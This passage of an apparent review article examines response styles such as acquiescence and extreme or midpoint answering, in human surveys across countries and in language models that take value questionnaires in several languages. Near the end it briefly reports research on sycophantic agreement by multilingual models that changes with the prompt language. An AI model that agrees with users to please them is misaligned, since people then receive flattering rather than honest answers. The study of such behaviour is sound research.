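# Response styles and answer-format effects when language models take value surveys in different languages

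## What response styles are and how a language model takes a survey

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Social scientists have long used questionnaires to measure people's values, and researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, often in several languages. A questionnaire score reflects values, but it also reflects habits of answering that have little to do with the question, which survey researchers call response styles. Response styles differ between countries, and models have answering habits of their own. A change in a model's score from one language to another may therefore not reflect a difference in values.

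*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) tested how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, responds to the statement "To fully develop your talents, you need to have a job". The statement comes from the European Values Study, a long-running survey of European publics. The researchers presented it in eight languages, using the survey's own human translations. They asked 720 times in each language, varying only the order of the options, the symbols beside them and the last character of the text. The model's most frequent answer was agreement in five languages, neutrality in one and disagreement in two. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that could mean a 4 in one language and a 2 in another.

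The two-point difference could have several causes, and a single pair of scores is not enough to tell which of them apply. The model may reproduce opinions common among writers of each language, or it may agree more readily in one language, whatever the statement. The translation may have made the statement stronger, or the method of extracting an answer may work differently in the two languages.

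Such shifts also appear in scores that combine many items. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports model scores on an economic and a social axis, based on 62 matched items in English, Spanish and French. The scores differed by language, and most of the pattern remained when machine translations replaced the official Spanish and French versions, although one model's economic shift between Spanish and English shrank by almost a third. One translator's choice of words therefore probably does not explain the whole pattern, but an answering habit still might.

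### The styles and how researchers count them

A response style is a tendency to answer survey items in a certain way regardless of their content. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements, and disacquiescence is the tendency to disagree. Extreme responding is the tendency to choose the end points of a scale, and midpoint responding is the tendency to choose the middle. Strongly agreeing that torture is wrong does not by itself show a response style, but a person who chooses an end point for every item on the form probably has one.

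Response styles shift average scores, so Harzing (2022) warns in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* that a gap between two countries' scores may reflect only differences in how people fill in surveys. Response styles also create correlations. In *Response Styles in Survey Research*, Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe a case in which concern for one's health correlated at 0.28 with ethnocentrism, for no obvious reason. Correcting for response styles reduced the correlation to 0.02.

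The simplest measures are counts. Suppose a respondent answers ten statements on the 1 to 5 scale with 5, 5, 4, 5, 1, 4, 5, 3, 5, 4. There are five 5s, three 4s, one 3 and one 1.

| Index | Calculation | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme share | answers of 1 or 5, over all answers | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Midpoint share | answers of 3, over all answers | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| Net acquiescence | agreements minus disagreements, over all answers | (8 − 1)/10 = 0.7 |
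| Net acquiescence, log form | ln[(agreements + 1)/(disagreements + 1)] | ln(9/2) ≈ 1.50 |
| Extreme responding, log form | ln[(extreme + 1)/(non-extreme + 1)] | ln(7/5) ≈ 0.34 |
| Mean distance from midpoint | average of how far each answer lies from 3 | 1.5 of a possible 2 |

The log forms come from *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles* (Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert, 2010), which adds one to every count so that the log is defined even when a count is zero. A score of zero means equal numbers of agreements and disagreements, or of extreme and other answers. The distance measure, which *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) applies to human survey answers, uses more of the information in each answer but assumes that the steps of the scale are equally wide.

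None of these numbers shows a style by itself. If all ten statements praised hard work, 0.7 could come from someone who admires hard work and read every line with care. *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling* (Tempelaar, Rienties and Nguyen, 2020) reports on about a thousand first-year students who filled in several questionnaires for the same course. On one about their goals, with only positive items, they agreed with 80% of the statements, and net acquiescence was 0.73. On one about their emotions while studying, where 44 of the 54 items were negative in tone, they agreed with 33%, and net acquiescence was −0.18. The difference probably comes from the content of the items rather than a change in the students' response style.

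One remedy is to count responses across items so varied that no single opinion could produce agreement with all of them. Weijters and colleagues drew 21 items at random, each from a different and unrelated marketing scale. Answers to one item hardly predicted answers to another (average correlations between items ran from .03 to .10), so any pattern across all 21 was unlikely to reflect an opinion. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas recommend 10 to 14 such items per style indicator in studies of response styles, and five in ordinary surveys. They also report a comparison of this method with the simpler method of counting across the questionnaire's own items. The two methods gave the same overall level of acquiescence but barely matched on which respondents were acquiescent. They matched rather better for extreme responding.

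### Reverse-keyed items and balanced scales

The other remedy is to word some items in reverse. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item counts against the attitude being measured, as agreeing with "I feel sad" does in a measure of happiness. The researcher flips the answers to these items when scoring them, so 5 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2. A balanced scale has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so the high and low scores of someone who agrees with everything average out near the middle.

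In the earlier example of ten answers, the first five average 4.0 and the last five average 4.2. If all ten statements are forward-keyed, the score on the whole scale is 4.1. If the last five are reverse-keyed, their average becomes 1.8 after flipping, and the same answers score 2.9, which is about neutral.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, put this into a small model of an answer:

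answer = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The key is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse one. The trait is the attitude the scale is meant to measure, and the bias is a lean towards one end of the scale regardless of content. The trait moves answers to forward and reverse items in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. The trait estimate is therefore the midpoint plus half the difference between the forward and reverse averages, here 3 + (4.0 − 4.2)/2 = 2.9. The bias estimate is half their sum minus the midpoint, or (4.0 + 4.2)/2 − 3 = 1.1. This respondent has no marked opinion but leans more than a full point towards agreement. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for human respondents, bases its acquiescence index on the same averaging, with answers rescaled to 0–1, and reports the gap between a model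 and people in units of the spread among people.

Value questionnaires often have unequal numbers of items worded for and against the value they measure. Labat and colleagues used five European Values Study items on work: that one needs a job to develop one's talents, that money without work is humiliating, that people who don't work turn lazy, that work is a duty, and that it should come first. Agreeing with any of them counts as a stronger work ethic. Of the five items on the environment, one favours protecting it and four play the matter down. If a model's answers in one language are all half a point more agreeable, its average work ethic score rises by 0.5 and its average environmental concern score falls by 0.3, because agreement raises the score on one environmental item and lowers it on the other four. A researcher could report two plausible-looking shifts in values when the model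 is only more inclined to agree in that language.

For uneven sets like these, Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, calculate net acquiescence separately for positively and negatively worded statements, then average the two results so that the larger group does not dominate. They calculate the extreme share the same way.

Balancing a scale by reversing half the statements does not correct for extreme responding, since a 1 is as extreme as a 5. People also sometimes answer reversed statements inconsistently for reasons other than a wish to agree. In the survey by Weijters and colleagues, respondents who contradicted themselves on a statement and its reversal had mostly disagreed with both (39%, against 2% for double agreement), which acquiescence cannot explain. The same may be true of models. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), another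 audit of synthetic respondents, found several whose excess agreement came almost entirely from reverse-keyed items, and interpreted this as a sign of trouble with reversed and negated wording more than of a general tendency to agree.

### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that equal scores mean the same thing in every group or language being compared. To make this precise, researchers often model each answer as a starting level, plus a slope times the attitude, plus noise. The slope, or "loading", is how far the answer moves when the attitude moves by one unit. If the slopes are equal in two groups, a researcher can compare how attitudes are related in each. Comparing averages also requires equal starting levels. Stronger acquiescence in one group raises its starting level on forward-keyed items, and extreme responding tends to steepen the slope.

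A respondent with no response style can still fail the condition, because answer labels change strength in translation. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites measurements in which English speakers placed "good" at 74 and "very good" at 87 on a scale of intensity. The Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101, so the Japanese word for "good" was stronger than the English "very good".

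*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) treats invariance as a necessary condition for any valid comparison between models and people. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, notes that Christian Welzel, who created the index of "emancipative values" it uses, rejects strict invariance as a requirement. It also notes that the index fails the test among humans, with only the part on reproductive choice passing across countries. That weakens the case for requiring models to pass fully, but it hardly makes an unexplained gap between two languages easier to interpret. The usual tests are also hard to apply, because they estimate slopes and starting levels from many respondents, and one model in two languages supplies very few. Meyer and colleagues count each model as a single respondent, which gives them 56.

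### From a prompt to a score

To survey a model, a researcher writes a prompt, which is the text that the model will continue. It usually contains an instruction, the statement, and the answer options, each labeled with a symbol such as a letter or number, and it often ends with a cue like "Answer:". The prompt language is the language of the question and its options. A person normally fills in a questionnaire in one sitting and can remember earlier answers. A researcher surveying a model can either keep earlier items in the prompt or present each item separately, as Meyer and colleagues did in their main analysis.

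The answer options can affect survey results, even with human respondents. Weijters and colleagues found that the percentage agreeing with statements of buying intention ranged from 22.6% to 60.6%, depending on how many options they offered and which ones they labelled. Details that a person would hardly notice may also affect a model's answers. Labat and colleagues used all 120 orders of five options, two kinds of symbol and three ways of ending the prompt, for a total of 720 versions per language.

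The model reads the prompt as a string of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It then assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an invented example, the options A to E run from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.20. In practice, some probability also goes to other tokens.

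First-token reading takes the most probable option as the answer, here D, or "agree". Labat and colleagues used this method. It needs one pass through the model and always gives the same result for the same prompt. However, it requires access to the model's probabilities, and the most probable symbol does not always match what the model would go on to write.

In text reading, the model writes a reply, and a rule, a person or another model extracts the answer from it. Software builds the reply by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. It may sample, which means drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. Meyer and colleagues used temperature zero, forced the open models to produce a valid option, and searched the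 commercial models' written replies for an answer. The reply can also be open text instead of a choice from a list. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, uses open-text answers alongside a five-point scale, partly because the agree/disagree format may itself encourage acquiescence.

These choices affect the style indices. With the invented probabilities above, first-token reading returns a 4 every time, so the extreme and midpoint shares are both 0. If the researcher instead samples one-letter replies from the same model with the same prompt, a quarter of them will be end points and 15% will be midpoints, and the average answer will drop from 4 to 3.7. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a model avoids the ends of the scale, even if the model computed the same probabilities in both.

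### The main questionnaires

The World Values Survey is a questionnaire on family, work, religion, politics and morals, given in repeated rounds to people in many countries. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gave items from it to 106 models in about 31.8 million queries, and marked which of ten basic values an answer to each item counts towards or against. The European Values Study covers similar topics in Europe, and Labat and colleagues used 24 of its five-point items.

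The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight a respondent gives to different moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and authority. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave the questionnaire's second version and items from the World Values Survey to ten American and ten Chinese models, in both English and Chinese. The study compares the pattern of a model's ratings with that of a population, and acknowledges that a tendency to rate everything high or low can distort the result.

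The Political Compass is an online test that places respondents on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian, based on whether they agree or disagree with political statements. It has no neutral option, so a model that would have chosen the middle must agree or disagree, and a midpoint share cannot be calculated.

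## Response styles in human surveys across countries and languages

Cross-cultural psychologists and market researchers have measured national response styles for decades. If a model's answers in Japanese or Spanish show a response style, an obvious guess is that the model learned it from text by speakers of that language. That guess can only be right if speakers of a language share a recognisable style, and if the style depends on their language rather than their country.

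### How much countries differ

Baumgartner and Steenkamp's *Response styles in marketing research* (2001) examined five response styles in large representative samples of consumers from 11 European Union countries: agreement, disagreement, extreme responding, midpoint responding and "noncontingent" responding, which is careless or random answering. The styles shifted scores systematically, and the shift depended on the scale's share of reverse-keyed items and the distance of the average answer from the midpoint. Suppose that extreme responding in one country stretches every answer's distance from a midpoint of 3 by half. An average of 3.6 on a statement that people mildly favour would become 3.9, an average of 2.4 on one they mildly reject would become 2.1, and an average of 3.0 would not change. Extreme responding would therefore raise the country's scores on some values and lower them on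 others.

Ratings can differ between countries because people hold different opinions or because they use the rating scale differently. In *Response Styles In Rating Scales*, Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen (2004) analysed three sets of marketing data from Greece, Italy, Spain, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Respondents in the Mediterranean countries agreed more and gave more extreme answers than those in north-western Europe. The ratings also departed from national consumer statistics and from people's reports of their own behaviour, which suggests that stronger opinions alone do not explain the difference.

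Nations that show high acquiescence in one survey tend to show it in others. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Smith compared seven published surveys, each covering at least 34 nations, and estimated each nation's acquiescence from its average answers to unrelated items. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016) report in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* that estimates from different surveys correlated at between .5 and .7, although the items and samples differed. The exception was a survey that asked people to describe how others in their society behave. Correlations of .5 to .7 mean that two surveys share between a quarter and a half of their variation across nations. None of the seven surveys had reverse-keyed items, so part of the shared variation could reflect a sincere readiness to call many things important rather than acquiescence.

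Harzing (2006) compared 26 countries in *Response styles in cross-national survey research*, and her later summary, *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, describes the regional patterns. Japanese respondents agreed least, disagreed most and used the midpoint most. People in northern and western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than people in southern Europe and most of Latin America, with France in between. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also favoured the midpoint and avoided both ends of the scale, but unlike the Japanese they seldom disagreed. Malaysia and India showed nearly the opposite pattern to China's. Within Malaysia, ethnic Chinese respondents mostly fell between the Malays and the respondents in China and Hong Kong. In eastern Europe, Russians and Poles disagreed often and used the midpoint little, while Bulgarians and Lithuanians did the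 reverse.

Smith and colleagues' own data allow a rough check on this map. They surveyed 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations and measured acquiescence as each person's average answer to 19 statements on a scale from 1 to 6. Nine of the statements were reverse-keyed, so the set was nearly balanced. The two Japanese groups averaged 3.50 and 3.52, below the overall average of 3.63 but above Norway (3.42) and both British groups (3.43 and 3.46). The two Peruvian groups scored high (3.86 and 4.01), but the three Brazilian groups scored below average (3.48 to 3.53). The researchers recruited people through acquaintances and community groups, so a single group's average may differ noticeably from its population's. Still, the Latin American pattern looks less consistent here than in Harzing's summary.

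Most of the variation in response styles lies between people in the same country. *Response Styles and Personality Traits*, by He, Bartram and colleagues, analysed 184,433 respondents in 26 countries and found that country accounted for 6% of the variation in agreement, 10% in midpoint use and 15% in the use of end points. Smith and colleagues chose their groups to cover more cultural variety, and found that group accounted for about a quarter of the variation in both agreement and extreme responding. Large national gaps still appear in commercial research. *Response Scales Across Countries* (2021), from the payroll company ADP's research institute, reports acquiescence in bands from .35–.38 to .77–.78.

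### Proposed causes

The usual explanation for acquiescence is collectivism, the priority of the group over the individual. On this account, open disagreement disturbs harmony, so people who value harmony tend to agree, even with a questionnaire. Much of the evidence relies on country scores by Geert Hofstede, who placed nations on dimensions such as individualism, power distance (how far people accept unequal power) and uncertainty avoidance (how poorly they tolerate ambiguity). Van Dijk and colleagues correlated these scores with response styles in eight questionnaires from the International Social Survey Programme, a yearly survey of many countries. The median correlation between individualism and agreement was −.55. The correlations between wealth and agreement were nearly as strong, at −.48 for a measure of affluence and −.52 for the Human Development Index, which combines income, education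 and life expectancy. Rich countries also tend to be individualist, and with a couple of dozen countries it is hard to separate the effects of wealth and individualism.

Evidence on individuals gives the harmony account a little support. Smith and colleagues describe a 2008 study of business managers in 38 nations, in which people agreed more if they saw themselves as interdependent with others or lived in a collectivist nation. The effect was strongest when both were true. Smith and colleagues then broke collectivism into parts, using seven measures of how people see themselves in relation to others. Groups one standard deviation higher on similarity to others were 0.58 standard deviations higher in agreement. The figure was 0.46 for openness to influence and 0.37 for harmony, while a sense of connection to others made no difference. However, the largest effect, 0.61, came from self-interest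 as opposed to commitment to others. The researchers had not predicted this effect, and self-interest had no link to collectivism in their data. They also tested each measure in a separate model, so the effects overlap.

The case that power distance causes acquiescence is weaker. Harzing found more agreement where power distance was high, which would make sense if people defer to whoever wrote the statement. Van Dijk and colleagues found only a modest median correlation (.25). Smith and colleagues report that a 2005 study by Johnson and others found more agreement where power distance was lower. That study measured acquiescence in only ten nations, but its measure was stricter than most because it counted people as acquiescent when they agreed with both a statement and its near opposite. There is a better case that uncertainty avoidance causes extreme responding. Its median correlation with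 the use of end points in the data of Van Dijk and colleagues was .64, the highest they found for any country characteristic. They reason that an end point expresses an unambiguous opinion.

Hamamura, Heine and Paulhus (2008), in *Cultural Differences in Response Styles*, proposed that East Asians prefer the midpoint because of dialectical thinking, a tolerance for holding apparently contradictory beliefs. People who see both sides will find fewer statements plainly true or false. The researchers first looked at 4,835 answers to a ten-item self-esteem scale. Japanese students chose the midpoint for 2.70 items on average, North Americans of East Asian heritage for 1.96 and North Americans of European heritage for 1.15. These differences do not establish a response style, because the Japanese students also had lower self-esteem scores, close to the middle of the range, and people with middling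 self-esteem would choose the midpoint even if they had no general preference for it.

Their second study removed that difficulty by counting midpoints only on items where the two groups' averages did not differ. At the University of British Columbia, 72 students who spoke a European language at home and 86 who spoke an East Asian one rated themselves on 75 personality items, of which the researchers kept 26. On average, students of East Asian heritage chose the midpoint 4.91 times and the others 3.94 times, a small difference of borderline statistical significance. They also scored higher on a questionnaire about dialectical thinking (4.11 against 3.87 on a seven-point scale). When the researchers used both heritage and dialectical thinking to predict midpoint use, only dialectical thinking remained a predictor. This supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't settle it, because the study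 took all its measures at one time and its participants were students at one Canadian university. The dialectical thinking questionnaire also used a rating scale, so response styles could have affected its scores too, although the researchers argue that both groups' averages were too close to the midpoint for either style to have raised them.

Smith and colleagues stress self-reliance as a possible cause of extreme responding. Individuals who saw themselves as self-reliant used the end points more in both of the study's answer formats. The paper's abstract extends this link to whole cultures, but the estimated effects at that level (0.11 and 0.16 standard deviations) were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Self-consistency, the view that one is the same person in every setting, was a better predictor at the cultural level, with an effect of 0.35 in both formats. This fits earlier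 findings of more extreme answers in cultures that value an unchanging self and firm beliefs.

Some relations between country characteristics and response styles change sign between studies. de Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues (2008), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Extreme Response Style in Marketing Research*, modelled the answers of 12,506 consumers in 26 countries. According to He and colleagues, this study linked individualism to more extreme responding, while Van Herk and colleagues linked it to less. The analysis by He and colleagues also pointed to less. Different samples may explain some of the disagreement, and different ways of counting response styles explain more. He and colleagues counted "agree" but not "strongly agree" as acquiescence, to keep it separate from extreme responding, and found more acquiescence in highly developed countries, where most other researchers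 find less.

### Separating language from country

Nearly all of these comparisons confound country with language, because Japanese people answered in Japanese and Germans in German. Smith and colleagues list the questionnaire language for each of their 55 groups, which allows a first comparison of groups that share a language. Average agreement among the nine groups that answered in Spanish ran from 3.45 in urban Spain to 4.01 in rural Peru, almost the full range across all groups (3.42 to 4.03). Among the ten groups that answered only in English, it ran from 3.43 in rural Britain to 3.97 among the Bafut of Cameroon. Use of end points also varied widely among the groups that answered in Spanish, from 1.7 of the 19 statements for urban Peruvians to 7.2 for the Mapuche of Chile. These differences make it hard to identify a single Spanish response style that a model should have learned.

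To isolate the effect of language, researchers have to vary it within one population. Some early studies gave the same bilingual people a questionnaire once in each language. The results were mixed, and respondents may have tried to repeat their first answers. Harzing (2004), in *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, therefore gave each student only one version. In 14 countries, collaborators handed out the questionnaire in English or in the students' own language, as randomly as they could, and a group of British students answered in English for comparison. The questions covered cultural values (such as the importance of hard work, hierarchy or independence), the features of an ideal job, and reasons for choosing an elective course. Harzing expected the questions about electives to be culturally neutral.

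Harzing was testing cultural accommodation. Yang and Bond had suggested in 1980 that people who learn a second language may unconsciously take on some of the attitudes that go with it. A Mexican student who answers in English should then answer more like British students than one who answers in Spanish. This effect can only appear where the two countries differ to begin with, so she kept only the comparisons in which native-language answers differed from British ones.

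| Questions | Scales × countries | Native-language answers differed from British | English version also differed from native version | Of these, English version closer to British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values | 84 | 51 | 25 | 23 |
| Ideal job | 56 | 34 | 16 | 14 |
| Electives | 42 | 21 | 5 | 5 |

Language made a difference in about half of the comparisons on values and jobs and a quarter of those on electives. In 42 of the 46 cases, it moved answers in the direction that accommodation predicts.

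Despite the paper's title, these are differences in which values students put above others, not in response style. Before comparing the answers, Harzing standardised them within each person and block of questions by subtracting the person's average for the block and dividing by the spread of their answers. A student who answers 5, 5, 4 and one who answers 3, 3, 2 then have identical scores. This removes most of any general tendency to agree or to choose the ends of the scale.

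Some of the 42 cases may also have causes other than accommodation. The British students and the students who answered in English read the same words, so if a translation made a statement stronger or weaker, the native-language answers would differ from those of both groups, which would look like accommodation. Harzing's collaborators had a second translator put each version back into English to catch such shifts, but that may miss a difference in strength. The selection of comparisons also makes the results more one-sided, because where chance had pushed a native-language average away from the British one, a second sample from the same country would tend to be closer to the British average. But chance alone is very unlikely to produce 46 differences in 106 comparisons, so the language probably did affect the answers, whether through the students' attitudes or through the wording.

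Harzing (2005), in *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, analysed unstandardised answers from a larger sample of 3,419 students in 24 countries, half of whom answered in English. She calculated an F-value for each of 68 items, which compares the differences between countries with the spread of answers within them. It was significantly lower in English for 58 items. For the statement that people should sacrifice enjoyment to accomplish important things, it fell from 19.1 to 3.4. Accommodation would explain this, and so would smaller national differences in response style when everyone answers in English. A uniform pull towards the midpoint would not explain it by itself, because it would also shrink the spread within countries and leave the F-value about the same. Translation errors are again a possible explanation. Harzing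 argues that errors in individual items or languages would have little effect across 68 items and 24 countries, but an error in either direction raises the F-value, so errors in the native-language version add up instead of cancelling.

The direct evidence that language affects response style comes from the 26-country study, in which Harzing found that English questionnaires drew more middle answers and native-language questionnaires more extreme ones. Students with better English also gave more extreme answers and fewer middle ones. This looks like caution in a second language, with respondents choosing the middle when they are not quite sure what a statement means. It gives little reason to think that native speakers of two languages answer differently because of the languages themselves. For a language model, the nearest parallel to a second language might be one that was scarce in its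 training text.

Even the effect of language on the content of answers seems to depend on the type of question. *Language effects in international mail surveys* (Harzing, 2018) describes a later study in 17 countries that replaced general statements with six short leadership scenarios, such as rewarding staff or resolving a conflict. Within countries, people responded almost the same way to the native-language and English versions, while differences between countries remained.

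### Styles that change with the question

National response styles can vary with the format and topic of the questions, although a response style is supposed to hold whatever the question. In *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006) varied the question format in a quasi-experiment. They found that national differences in style were not stable across formats, and that the styles affected comparisons between countries inconsistently. Van Dijk and colleagues compared topics across the same 16 countries. Country accounted for 23% of the variation in agreement on questions about the family, but only 4% on questions about the role of government. For extreme answers, it accounted for 20% on social inequality and 3% on religion. They suggest that national differences in style are larger on personally relevant topics.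 The result for family questions fits this explanation, but country accounted for only 6% of the variation in agreement on social inequality, which a panel of Dutch respondents had rated just as relevant as family.

The labels at the ends of a scale also affect how often respondents choose the end points. In a 2012 study that Harzing summarises in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, Chinese, Australian and German respondents judged employees' behaviour on ten-point scales. They used the end points more when the scale ran between opposites (typically Australian to typically Chinese) than when it ran from low to high performance. On the scale between opposites, people who had studied differences between countries chose the end points more often, probably because they felt surer of their answers.

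Smith and colleagues give the clearest demonstration, because the same people answered in two formats. Besides answering the agree/disagree statements, respondents read 21 short portraits, such as one of a woman to whom "thinking up new ideas and being creative is important", and rated how much each person was like them. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed this format partly to avoid the problems of agree/disagree scales. Across the 55 groups, the correlation between the two formats was .83 for extreme responding and .11 for acquiescence. Across individuals, the correlation for acquiescence was −.01.

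The Baganda of Uganda had the sixth-highest agreement of the 55 groups on the statements and the fourth-lowest on the portraits. Thais were below average on the statements and third-highest on the portraits. Japan's position also changed, with its two groups lowest on the portraits. The two sets of items also differ in content, which could explain part of this, but Smith and colleagues point out that extreme responding should then have changed too, and it barely did. The correlations of .5 to .7 from 2004 do not contradict these results, since all seven of those surveys used agree/disagree or similar scales. National acquiescence seems to be fairly consistent within one kind of scale and nearly unrelated between kinds, whereas extreme responding is more consistent between them. To know whether a model has inherited a country's tendency to agree, a researcher would therefore need human data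 in the same format.

### Error or way of communicating

Psychologists also disagree about whether a response style is an error. Peter Smith described acquiescence in 2004 as part of how people in a given culture communicate, and Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that styles are more than a nuisance to eliminate. If people in one country habitually soften what they say and people in another put things strongly, their questionnaire answers will differ in the same way.

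He and colleagues offer the most careful argument for this view. Most personality tests use rating scales, so a response style could by itself produce a link between style and personality. To avoid this, they used a test in which people choose, from small sets of statements, the ones most and least like them, so they cannot agree with everything or favour the ends of a scale. The test results came from 113,480 working adults in 39 countries, and the response styles came from separate national surveys. Countries with more extreme answers and fewer midpoint answers scored higher on competitiveness and on a preference for facts and figures, and lower on modesty. Competitiveness and the preference for facts still predicted these styles after the researchers allowed for development and individualism. They conclude that correcting for style can remove real personality differences.

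The argument is stronger for extreme and midpoint responding than for acquiescence, which had no significant correlation with any of the 32 traits in the country comparison. A response style can also reflect a real cultural difference and still distort scores. For example, if people in one country agree more because agreement is polite there, their higher score on a work ethic scale is not evidence that they care more about work.

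In *People Use Scales Differently*, He, Chi and van de Vijver (2021) allow that either reading could be right, and advise researchers to take account of response styles in both cases. Smith and colleagues hold that researchers should always estimate style, and that whether to discount it depends on what they want to measure. They note that the World Values Survey does not model style, which in effect treats acquiescence as part of the values. When researchers compare a language model with World Values Survey averages, those averages still include each country's response style.

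## Four explanations of why a model's answers change with the language

There are four main explanations for why a model's score changes with the prompt language. The model may have learned different values from the people who write in each language, or it may have learned their response styles. Its answers may depend so heavily on the questionnaire format that they reveal no values. Or it may reach roughly the same judgment in every language and only express it differently.

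### Community values

Language models learn from human writing, and most Japanese text comes from people in Japan. If they care about different things from Americans, a model that predicts text well should continue a Japanese prompt differently from an English one. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, argues that models absorb moral norms along with the languages they learn, and may carry English norms into other languages because English dominates the training text. Labat and colleagues call a model whose answers change with the language a "multitude", and one that answers alike in every language a "polyglot". *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) similarly counts GPT-4o in French and GPT-4o in Arabic as two respondents.

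*Made-in China, Thinking in America*, a study of Chinese and American models, offers some direct support. Twenty models answered 36 items on moral concerns and 19 World Values Survey items on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. The researchers compared each model's average answers with the answers of about 1,000 people on the moral items and 5,000 on the others, all from China or the United States. They first standardised the ratings within each person and each model, which removes any general tendency to rate high or to spread ratings widely. The similarity between a model and a person then works like a correlation, where 1 means the same pattern of ratings and 0 means unrelated patterns.

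Similarity was higher when the prompt language matched the person's country. The gain was .017 on the moral items and .042 on the World Values items, compared with overall averages of .207 and .430. Telling a model that it was Chinese or American had about the same effect (.014 and .038). Because of the standardisation, a uniform response style cannot explain the gain from language.

The gain is small, however, compared with the models' lean towards Americans. Even when the models answered in each group's own language, they resembled Americans more than Chinese people by about .18 on the moral items and .30 on the World Values items. Supporters of the community-values explanation can reply that other influences outweigh the community's. The researchers suggest two: about half of the text on the web is in English, and developers train models to avoid harm, which may be why the models, like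 the Americans, rated care for others so highly.

Even the small gain might come from the translation. If the Chinese participants and the models read the same Chinese wording, a translation that made an act sound worse would have pushed both towards the same answer. The moral questionnaire is also a weak benchmark for Chinese values, because the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to the ratings of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants.

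Other studies also find that the local language helps only a little. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models to predict how appropriate people in different societies would find certain behaviours. Prompting in the local language reduced the error within a society by 0.02 to 0.11 scale points. Aksoy's models unexpectedly rated purity, the concern with bodily and spiritual contamination, higher in Western languages than in Eastern ones. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* notes that a Western lean in models usually appears as low purity ratings. A change of language can therefore change the answers without bringing them closer to the speakers' values.

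*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) found a larger role for language without using a questionnaire. The researchers had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Most of the variation (88%) was between passages from the same combination. Language and its interaction with topic accounted for 62% of the remaining variation, and all effects involving the choice of model accounted for 12% of it.

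All 11 models showed a similar pattern across languages and topics, and the average of ten models predicted the remaining one with a mean correlation of .61. Training on much the same text would produce this similarity. But the pattern matched World Values Survey data no better than chance, which counts against the idea that it reflects the speakers' values. The models also received the same translated prompts, so a quirk of translation could have shifted all their answers in the same way. Swapping one stance word for a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 units on average, compared with 0.284 for a change of language. Translation effects would have to be larger than the synonym effect to explain the whole difference between languages, but they could explain part of it.

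### Inherited response style

A model may instead have learned how the speakers of a language answer questions. This is mostly a hypothesis, based mainly on what training text contains. A model that learns to predict text learns not only what people think but also how bluntly they disagree, how often they hedge and how freely they use words like "absolutely". If acquiescence is part of how people in a culture communicate, as Peter Smith proposed, it should also appear in their letters, reviews and forum posts. A model could also learn how writers in a language use a scale from ratings on the web, such as the stars beside product reviews. Given a five-point item in Japanese, a model might then choose the midpoint more often than it would in English, as Japanese respondents do.

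This argument is weakest where it assumes that habits from prose carry over to questionnaires. People rarely publish their completed questionnaires, so the model would have to pick up a response style from other kinds of text. In humans, acquiescence hardly carried over even between the two kinds of questionnaire that Smith and colleagues used. Extreme responding did carry over, so a model is more likely to inherit it than acquiescence.

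Many languages are also spoken by several communities with different response styles. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) chose languages spoken mainly in one country, because text in a shared language such as Spanish may mix the values of many countries. Such text may also mix response styles, which vary widely among Spanish speakers. A fair test would therefore use languages such as Japanese, where researchers know roughly which style to expect. Training after the initial learning from text could also weaken a style the model learned from that text, or give the model a new one in every language.

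Little of the existing evidence bears directly on inheritance. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for acquiescence bias in people, and notes that the first explicit test for the same bias in models found no consistent pattern. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that the shares of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral replies depended on the prompt language in every model it tested, most strongly in Claude (0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1). These shares don't show whether a model agrees more readily in one language or expresses a different opinion in it. They would support inheritance only if models agreed more in the languages whose speakers agree more.

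### Products of the questionnaire format

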